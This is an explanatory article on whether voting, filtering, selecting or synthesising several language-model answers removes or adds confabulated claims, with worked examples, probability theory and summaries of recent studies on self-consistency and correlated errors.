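# Does combining several model answers remove confabulated content or add to it?

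## Confabulation and the ways to combine several answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of its statements read as fact but have no basis in the user's material or in anything known about the world. Most people call this hallucination, though some researchers prefer the word confabulation. One common remedy is to collect several answers to the same question, from one model or from different models, and combine them. The combined answer may contain less confabulated content than a single answer, or more.

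Suppose a user gives a model the same request five times: "What did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize for? Add a little about his life." Together, the five answers make ten distinct claims, where a claim is the smallest statement that someone could check on its own.

| Claim | True? | Answers that contain it | Agreement count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the prize for the photoelectric effect | yes | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
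| Born in Ulm | yes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Worked at the patent office in Bern | yes | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| Became a US citizen in 1940 | yes | 4, 5 | 2 |
| Turned down the presidency of Israel | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Failed mathematics at school | no | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Played the cello | no | 1 | 1 |
| Died in Boston | no | 2 | 1 |
| Won the prize for relativity | no | 4 | 1 |
| Married three times | no | 5 | 1 |

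Einstein played the violin, died in Princeton and married twice. The claims that he played the cello, died in Boston, married three times and won the Nobel Prize for relativity are scattered errors, since each appears in only one of the five answers. The claim that he failed mathematics is a repeated error. He was good at the subject, but the legend is popular and appears in four answers, as many as give the true reason for the prize.

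From here on, "confabulation" means any content stated as fact that neither the model's input nor established knowledge supports, so it covers both kinds of error. The definition in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, is about as broad. It includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

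The best-known technical definition is narrower. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of its examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D. In another, a different model asked what the protein STARD10 does gave it a role in cell migration, then in meiotic recombination, then in lipid metabolism. To detect such cases, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and grouped those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. They then computed the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p in the simplest version is the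 share of answers in a group. Five identical answers give 0, five different ones give 1.61, and the four-to-one split over Einstein's prize gives 0.50. Across 30 combinations of task and model, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time.

This measure would largely miss the legend about mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude errors that a model has learned from bad data because, they say, those errors have a different cause. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024).

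*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite case, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. It defines a confabulation as a confident error that survives every rephrasing of the question and every change of sampling settings tried. An error that gives way to a correct answer at least once is a "semantic illusion". With two small open models, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. For the median semantic illusion, though, the correct answer appeared in only 17% of rephrasings with one model and 13% with the other. An error can therefore be sensitive to wording and still make up most of a pool of answers.

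### Where the variation comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A full sequence of tokens drawn this way is called a sample. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "violin" 60%, "cello" 30% and "flute" 10% after "He played the". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and near zero the model almost always writes "violin".

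A low temperature therefore suppresses the cello without combining any answers. But if "failed mathematics" is the most likely continuation, lowering the temperature makes that legend more likely to appear. Drawing more samples does not help either, since it only gives a more exact estimate of how often the model repeats the mistake. Asking different models might help, provided they have not all learned the same legend.

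### Five operations on one pool

The pool is the set of answers to be combined, and the aggregator is whatever turns them into one output, such as a counting rule or another model. Nearly all aggregators in the literature fall into five types.

Voting returns the most common final answer. Here the photoelectric effect, which is correct, beats relativity by four votes to one. (Researchers call this self-consistency when one model reasons its way to each answer separately.) The vote applies only to the final answer, not to the rest of the text. If the system then showed the user one of the four winning answers in full, picked at random, it would show the legend three times in four.

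Selection returns one answer unchanged, so the result depends on the selector. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, drew ten answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest share of supported claims. In the Einstein example, that rule picks Answer 3, which contains only two claims, both true. A selector that favours fuller answers picks Answer 5, which includes the legend and the third marriage. Such a preference is common. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve model judges with human judges, and the models chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases and the humans in 60.2%.

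Consensus filtering keeps only claims whose agreement count reaches a threshold. A threshold of two removes all four scattered errors, but also one true claim, the presidency of Israel, which only one answer mentioned. Higher thresholds make the result worse. A threshold of three also removes the US citizenship, and four removes the patent office, but the legend remains. A threshold of five removes everything. Counting agreement takes some judgement because an answer can omit a claim without disputing it, as Answer 3 does by not mentioning school. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes one way to distinguish these cases, in which a small language model compares the claim with each of 25 fresh answers and marks it as entailed, contradicted or neither.

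Union keeps every claim that any answer contains. The Einstein pool yields all ten, with two incompatible reasons for one prize.

Synthesis, also called fusion, gives the pool to a model that writes a new answer. The model may detect that the photoelectric effect and relativity cannot both be the reason, and drop the weaker candidate. It may also write that Einstein, having failed mathematics at school, taught himself the subject at the patent office in Bern, which no answer in the pool contained. Synthesis is the only one of the five operations that can output a claim with an agreement count of zero.

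### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Comparing these outputs requires counting unsupported claims, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the common procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into short statements of one fact each, and other annotators checked every statement against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. An answer's score is the share of its statements that are supported, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so later work mostly uses models for the splitting, searching and checking.

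This ratio is claim precision. Its counterpart, claim recall, is the share of the relevant true claims that an answer includes. The Einstein outputs score as follows if the five true claims in the first table are the only relevant ones. The synthesis row assumes a text that keeps the prize, Ulm, Bern, the citizenship and the legend, and adds the invented claim of self-teaching.

| Output | Claims | True | Claim precision | Claim recall |
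|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single answer | 4.4 | 2.8 | 67% | 56% |
| Voting, final answer only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Selection of Answer 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Selection of Answer 5 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| Consensus filtering, threshold 2 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Consensus filtering, threshold 4 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| Union | 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Synthesis | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% |

The two outputs with perfect precision scores are also the shortest. As Min and colleagues themselves pointed out, a general weakness of the measure is that a model can score higher by often declining to answer or by stating fewer facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found an extreme case when they retrained one model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced 0.6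 claims per answer, compared with 27.6 for the original model. On a second set of prompts, the same method's answers often contained no claims. Its precision there was 0.101 when those answers were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

Precision therefore has to be reported with recall, which is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the true things worth saying about Einstein. A common substitute divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target, K, and caps the result at one. Amatya and colleagues found that taking K from a different set of models changed the combined score of identical answers by more than 0.1. The substitute also does not measure whether the supported claims are relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model trained by Chen and colleagues replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about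 immigration law.

The reference used to check claims can also introduce errors. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that write at length. In a hand audit of 300 claims, counting only the cases where both annotators agreed, the automatic scorer was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so published rates of unsupported content are probably somewhat too high. Checking claims one at a time can also make merged text look more accurate than it is. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes facts about Dick Hanley of American football and Dick Hanley the swimmer. The paragraph scores 100% because every sentence is true of one of them. An aggregator that joins parts of different answers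 can easily produce this kind of text.

Many studies of combined answers report no claim-level score. Some report a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer, but this can move in the opposite direction from precision. When Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ 32B with its non-reasoning counterpart, the judge preferred QwQ 68.0% of the time, although its claim precision was 38.3% and its counterpart's was 51.4%. They also trained a model on pairs of more and less precise answers. Its precision rose by 22.8 points, but it won only 37.8% of comparisons with the version before training. Length explains part of this mismatch. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human judges preferred the better of two texts 70.3% of the time when it was longer, and 43.7% of the time after the experimenters made it the shorter one.

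Other studies score only the final answer. Answers 1, 2 and 5 would all pass such a test even though they contain the legend, and real models also produce correct answers alongside fabricated content. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checked a chemistry model's written reasoning against the molecules themselves. For about 31% of the model's exactly correct answers, the reasoning included at least one chemical group that appeared in neither the question nor any answer, and fabrication was almost uncorrelated with correctness. On trivia questions, however, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning with a false intermediate fact led to the right answer less often than reasoning without one on the same question. Even there, the final answer is only a weak sign of what the rest of the text contains.

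### When the answer is oversight data

Developers use some model output only to train another AI system or to check how one behaves. Labels, critiques, explanations and reports used this way are oversight data.

The smallest item is a preference label, a record that a judge rated Answer 5 above Answer 3. The label contains no claim about Einstein, but training on it rewards every claim in Answer 5, including the false one about a third marriage as well as the true one about the patent office. Chen and colleagues based their labels on measured claim precision, but they still had to keep the two answers in each pair within 10% of each other in length so that the model would not simply learn to write less.

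A written critique makes claims, and those claims can be confabulated too. For example, a critique might say, "Answer 3 fails to mention that Einstein failed mathematics." Einstein did not fail mathematics, so this criticism marks down the only answer in the pool without an error. Five critics that had learned the same false story would agree on the criticism.

An explanation of a model's internal state might be a sentence such as "this pattern of activity in the network represents failing an exam". Such a sentence is hard to verify with a check that does not rely on agreement within the pool. No encyclopedia describes the pattern, so someone has to test the explanation on the network itself, for instance by altering the activity and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

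## What probability theory predicts

The oldest mathematical result about combining answers is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies when a group decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that voters are competent (each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half) and independent (whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is). Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

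Majority voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. With three independent voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). If p = 0.6, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, which is better than a single voter. If p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse.

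| Votes | Each vote right 60% of the time | Each vote right 40% of the time | Half the questions at 85%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

The competence assumption can be weaker when a question has more than two possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the most common answer in a large enough group will be correct as long as each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right date for a battle in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong dates. The right date then almost always wins a large vote, although most samples are wrong. If instead 40% of the samples share one wrong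 date, that date almost always wins.

### Independent samples can still mislead

For a fixed question, repeated samples from one model satisfy the independence assumption exactly if the software draws them separately with the same prompt and settings (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*). If the model is usually wrong on that question, adding samples makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

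The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that jurors err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. In trials where an honest-looking witness lies, jurors may well err independently, but each is more likely to be wrong than right. Across all trials, jurors are mostly competent, but their errors tend to occur together because a lying witness misleads the whole jury. A question that a model has learned to answer wrongly is like a trial with a lying witness.

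The size of a majority is informative if one knows p, the chance that each vote is right. Each vote by which the majority leads multiplies the odds that it is right by p/(1 − p). Sasahara and colleagues work through a case with 14 votes, each right 70% of the time. Before anyone looks at the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is only 84.5%, because a lead of two gives odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. But a model that is right 30% of the time produces 8–6 splits equally often, and the odds are then 5.4 to 1 against the majority. A user cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies.

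### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The last column of the table describes a task in which a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 62.5%, well above one half. If the model were right 62.5% of the time on every question, 25 votes would raise accuracy to about 90%, but in the mixed task they lower it to 57.7%.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, explain this pattern by dividing questions into easy ones, where the majority answer would be right given unlimited votes, and hard ones, where it would be wrong. More votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. If each vote on a yes-or-no question has probability p of being right, going from K votes to K + 2 changes the accuracy by an amount proportional to (2p − 1)[p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2). The change shrinks quickly when p is 0.85,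 because the majority is soon almost always right, and slowly when p is 0.4. Most of the gain on easy questions therefore comes from the early votes, while accuracy on hard questions continues to fall as votes are added.

Accuracy rises and then falls as votes are added if accuracy on the easy questions is further from 50% than accuracy on the hard ones, and if there are enough easy questions for the first additional votes to help. With the accuracies in the table, easy questions must make up more than 35% of the task. (The published theorem reverses this second inequality, but the formula above and the paper's simulations agree with the version given here.) The best number of votes is about four for the half-and-half task, but about 30 if 60% of the questions have an accuracy of 65% and the rest have an accuracy of 40%. The predicted optimum matched the observed one in all fifteen simulated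 tasks.

Chen, Davis and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 400 answers to each question and drew from these to simulate votes of different sizes. On a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew towards 1,000. For one hard claim, the model chose the correct verdict in 34% of samples and "not enough evidence" in 56%. On high-school physics, they classed 53% of the questions as easy for the vote and 47% as hard. A stronger model would have fewer hard questions, but voting would still lower its accuracy on those.

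### From answers to claims

Each claim in a long answer has its own probability of appearing in a sample. Suppose that, for some prompt, a model can produce 20 true claims, each with probability 0.7; 40 scattered errors, each with probability 0.1; and two repeated errors, each with probability 0.8.

A single sample then contains on average 20 × 0.7 = 14 true claims, 40 × 0.1 = 4 scattered errors and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 repeated errors. That makes 19.6 claims, with a precision of 14/19.6, or 71%, and a recall of 70%. (Dividing one average by another gives a close approximation to the average precision.)

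With five samples, the union includes a claim if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 0.998 for a true claim, 0.410 for a scattered error and 0.9997 for a repeated error. Multiplying by the number of claims of each kind gives an expected 19.95 true claims, 16.4 scattered errors and 2.0 repeated errors. Recall is almost complete, but precision falls to 19.95/38.3, or 52%.

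A filter that keeps claims found in at least three of five samples includes a claim with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, where p is the probability that the claim appears in any one sample. This is 0.837 for a true claim, 0.0086 for a scattered error and 0.942 for a repeated error. The output has 16.7 true claims, 0.34 scattered errors and 1.88 repeated errors, for a precision of 88%. Recall is 84%, which is lower than for the union but higher than for a single sample, because a true claim missing from one sample usually appears in enough of the others to pass the filter.

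| Output | True claims | Scattered errors | Repeated errors | Claim precision | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 71% | 70% |
| Union | 20.0 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 52% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 19.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 79% | 97% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 88% | 84% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 10.6 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 88% | 53% |
| All 5 | 3.4 | under 0.01 | 0.7 | 84% | 17% |

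The filter removes more than nine in ten scattered errors but raises the number of repeated errors from 1.6 to 1.9, for the same reason that a majority vote makes any answer with a probability above one half more likely. Repeated errors make up 29% of the false claims in a single sample and 85% of those that remain after filtering. Stricter thresholds do not help, as with the legend about Einstein, because the repeated errors are more common than any individual true claim.

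Drawing more samples does not remove the repeated errors either. With a very large pool and a 60% threshold, all 20 true claims and both repeated errors pass while every scattered error fails, so precision levels off at 20/22, or 91%. With a 75% threshold, the true claims eventually fail too, and only the two repeated errors remain. The union of a very large pool contains all 62 claims and has a precision of 32%.

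Combining answers from different models can raise precision if the models make different errors. Suppose the five answers come from five models, each with two repeated errors of its own that each of the other four models states only 10% of the time. The true claims and scattered errors keep their earlier probabilities. Each of these ten repeated errors then passes the three-of-five filter about 4% of the time instead of 94%, and precision rises to 96%. If all five models have learned the same two errors, precision is again 88%.

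### How many independent votes a pool contains

A standard way to describe this dependence is to convert the pool into an equivalent number of independent votes. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent votes would produce that same variance if there were

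n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula to panels of language models and traces it to a 1965 textbook on survey sampling by the statistician Leslie Kish.

At a correlation of r = 0.35, 25 votes are equivalent to 25/9.4, or about 2.7, independent votes. Five votes are already equivalent to 2.1, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r, which is about 2.9. A correlation of 0.35 is realistic, as Kohli measured averages between 0.33 and 0.39 among nine models on three sets of language questions.

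The formula assumes that all voters have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation, which is not exactly true of real panels. Kohli also uses a method that does not require equal correlations, dividing n by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations. On the main dataset the two methods gave 2.16 and 2.18 votes, so unequal correlations made little difference there.

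A more serious limitation is that the formula describes the variance of the average vote and does not predict whether the majority will be right. In the mixed task from earlier, repeated samples are independent on each question, but their scores have a correlation of 0.22 across the whole task because some questions are harder than others. By the formula, 25 samples are worth about four independent votes. At 62.5% accuracy per vote, a majority of three independent votes would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of five 72%. The majority of 25 samples is actually right only 57.7% of the time, less often than a single vote, because on half of the questions the additional votes favour the wrong answer.

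The formula also leaves out which wrong answer each voter gives. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models this separately. In Liu's equations, each question has a random difficulty, which determines how often the models are right and makes their errors correlated. A model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s. Take five models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.35. All five are wrong together on 6.2% of questions, compared with 0.24% if their errors were independent. If s is 50%, all five give the most tempting wrong answer on only 0.2% of questions. If s is 90%, they do so on 3.6%, and no method based on agreement can detect the mistake on those questions. Given measured accuracy, correlation and patterns of wrong answers, Liu's equations predicted the accuracy of the combined answer on seven benchmarks with an average error of 0.03.

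Better weighting of the votes could in principle recover some of the accuracy lost to correlation. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study judges that are each better than chance but tend to make some mistakes together. They prove that, in some such cases, a rule that treats the judges as independent has a constant error rate however many judges are added, because it counts their joint mistakes as strong evidence. The best possible rule, which uses the true pattern of dependence, brings the error rate towards zero. Using it requires knowing that pattern, and estimating the pattern reliably requires questions with known answers.

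### Synthesis as a keep probability

Unlike voting and filtering, a synthesising model doesn't follow fixed rules, but two quantities can describe its behaviour. The keep probability k(c) is the chance that a claim with agreement count c ends up in the new answer, and λ is the average number of claims the model adds that were in none of the samples. For simplicity, we assume that all the added claims are false.

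The effect of a keep probability depends on what the pool contains at each agreement count. The averages for the five samples in the worked example are as follows.

| Agreement count | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 89% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 84% |

Write T(c) for the number of true claims in a row and F(c) for the number of false ones. The precision of the synthesis is then

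Σ k(c)T(c) / (Σ k(c)[T(c) + F(c)] + λ).

If the model keeps every claim and adds none, it produces the union, with 52% precision. If it keeps only the claims that appear in three or more answers, it produces the same result as the consensus filter, with 88% precision. If it keeps a random half of the claims, regardless of how many answers contain them, its answer is half as long as the union but has the same 52% precision. A shorter synthesis is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

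The dividing line between the two kinds of behaviour is a keep probability proportional to agreement, k(c) = c/5, where c is the number of samples that contain the claim. On average, the fraction of samples that contain a claim equals its probability of appearing in one sample. A model following this rule therefore writes an answer with an average of 14 true and 5.6 false claims, the same as a single sample, so combining five answers does not change precision.

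If the keep probability rises more steeply than this, synthesis acts more like a filter. With k(c) = (c/5)², precision is 81%, though the steeper rule also favours the repeated errors over the true claims. If the keep probability rises less steeply, synthesis acts more like a union. With k(c) = (c + 1)/6, which keeps a third of the claims with a count of one and all of those with a count of five, precision is 66%, below that of a single sample.

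Small departures from a filter can erase its advantage over a single sample. Suppose a model keeps every claim that appears at least twice and adds none of its own. Its precision is 79% if it drops all the claims that appear only once, but falls below a single sample's 71% if it keeps more than about 19% of them. In this pool, 96% of the claims that appear only once are false, though it might seem reasonable to include an interesting one. A synthesis that otherwise behaves like the three-of-five filter also loses its whole advantage over a single sample if it invents about 4.5 false claims per answer.

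Synthesis can also do better than any filter, because a model can judge a claim by its content as well as by how many answers contain it. If the model recognised as false half of the repeated errors that pass the three-of-five filter, and otherwise followed that filter, precision would rise from 88% to 93%. The calculation then needs separate probabilities for keeping true and false claims. A synthesising model that has learned the same errors as the models in the pool lacks this advantage, and may be at least as likely to keep false claims as true ones.

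Theory cannot supply any of these values, because the accuracy of individual answers does not determine how strongly their errors correlate, and a synthesising model's instructions do not determine its keep probabilities. Researchers have to measure the correlation by comparing errors on questions with known answers, and the keep probabilities by checking which claims in a pool are true and recording which ones the model keeps. In the worked example, the keep probability for claims that appear only once matters most, since they account for 13.1 of the 18.4 false claims in the pool and only 0.6 of the 20 true ones.

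## Voting on short answers

Most experiments on combined answers use questions with a short final answer, such as a number, an option letter or a yes or no, because a program can easily count identical answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 responses to each question, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most common one. They compared this with a single response that the model generated by choosing the most likely token at every step.

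Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Wang and colleagues suggested that the method works because correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to lead to different answers.

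As in the Einstein example, an answer that wins the vote can come with false details. PaLM's single response wrongly named Albany, Georgia, as the most populous Albany in the United States. Two sampled responses correctly disagreed, but one of them relied on population figures that Wang and colleagues acknowledged were not exactly right.

### Results on newer models

Recent models solve most problems of this kind at the first attempt, so gains as large as PaLM's are no longer possible. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled up to 15 solutions per problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and had another model pick the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. Errors fell by four-fifths, but this was a difference of at most eight problems. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several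 documents, 20 samples from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite added only 0.4 points.

The share of errors removed is a fairer measure than the gain in points when models start from different accuracies. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses this measure to compare open models that do and do not reason at length before answering. On MATH-500, a plain vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

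On harder problems, many errors remain after the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The most common of 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have fixed the rest. Ma and Zhang also let a second model overrule the vote if enough of its answers agreed on a different one. This did not clearly beat the more accurate model voting alone in any pairing.

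Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from each of two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The average still rose because the gains on other questions were larger than these losses. Chen, Davis and colleagues' division of questions into easy and hard predicts this pattern, and most of GPQA Diamond is hard for models this weak.

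Strong agreement among samples does not reliably show that the vote is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. When mini had to write out its reasoning, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

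Ding also found signs of the same overconfidence in an exploratory check of Claude models up to Opus 4.7. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these studies and probably make fewer errors, but we can't tell from higher accuracy alone whether the remaining errors are scattered or repeated.

### Five voting rules without a gain

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consensus is Not Verification* that voting among model answers cannot establish facts without an outside way to check them. They tested five open models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3 235B, on four sets of questions with two possible answers. BoolQ covers factual knowledge, Com2Sense covers common sense, and a 35-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge. The fourth set, which they wrote themselves, asks about events that happened after the models' training data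 ends. Each set except the exam subset has 100 questions.

For each question, they drew 25 samples per model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. They compared an ordinary majority vote with four alternatives. The first returns the answer with the highest self-reported confidence, the second weights votes by that confidence, and the third weights votes by how popular the model expects the answer to be. The fourth, called Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that receives more votes than predicted. The table averages their published results over the models at temperature 1.0, though the Com2Sense average omits Gemma.

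| Rule | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Future events | Com2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single answer | 20% | 72% | 51% | 64% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 74% | 50% | 46% |
| Highest confidence | 16% | 72% | 52% | 48% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 16% | 74% | 51% | 46% |
| Popularity-weighted vote | 19% | 72% | 49% | 44% |
| Surprisingly Popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule consistently beat a single answer. Pooling all five models, which gives 125 votes per question, did not produce a consistent gain either.

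These results are evidence against a large, general improvement, but the question sets are too small to exclude a modest one. For one model on 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a voting score is typically 16 to 20 points wide. On BoolQ, voting raised GPT-oss-20B's score from 74.0% to 79.9%, a gain of 5.9 points, compared with PaLM's gain of 4.2 points on the same benchmark in 2022. The prompts also asked for only a yes or no, without the written reasoning that Wang and colleagues used.

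Whether voting helps also depends on the questions. Single answers about future events were right only about half the time, so voting had no signal to amplify. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and when a question has two possible answers, this selects for errors that models share.

The Com2Sense scores are hard to explain. For three of the four models, the vote scored about 23 points below the average single answer. This is possible only if the correct answer averaged at least about a third of the votes on the questions that the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often come out differently when repeated, yet only 1.5% of the leading answers on Com2Sense differed between the two temperatures. The scoring may have contributed, since it discarded unreadable answers and counted ties as "false".

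Across all four sets, the leading answer changed with temperature in 2.9% of 1,575 model-question pairs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature does not make samples independent. But the leading answer would also be stable in a large vote over independent samples. The result suggests that raising the temperature seldom overturns a repeated error.

### Looking for an informed minority

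Dražen Prelec and colleagues published the Surprisingly Popular rule in 2017 for cases in which most voters are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will vote. Suppose 80% of voters think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of voters to say so. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% of voters to choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Philadelphia receives only 80% of the votes, which is less than predicted, so the rule correctly rejects it.

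The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and expect most others to get it wrong. There is little reason to expect such a minority among samples that all come from one model. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted the votes much better than they judged whether an answer was correct. The rule scored within about six points of the majority vote for every model and question set.

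On the exam questions, reversing the rule's recommendation gave the right answer 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that the rule's signal can favor wrong answers. But reversing the ordinary majority vote would have worked about as well, averaging 81% across the models. The likely reason is how the exam's makers selected its questions.

To test whether models agree even when there is nothing to know, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models made the same choice more often than their preferences for particular letters would explain. The correlation reached 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may have reacted to the same superficial cue, such as a letter in the string. Models can therefore agree without any knowledge, but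 the experiment does not measure how often they agree on a false fact.

### Why voting works in mathematics

Combining answers can improve accuracy in mathematics without a verifier, which is a check that does not rely on agreement among the pooled answers. Self-consistency only counts answers, yet it raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 17.9 points. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of combined answers in mathematics to verifiers, but that explains only the methods that test each candidate answer, for instance with a proof checker.

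Wang and colleagues' original explanation fits better, because when wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Althoubi tested this by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same question match, using Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Benchmark | Possible answers | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning off | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning on |
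|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | open | 14% | 26% |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | open | 22% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | open | 38% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 60% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | four options | 65% | 77% |

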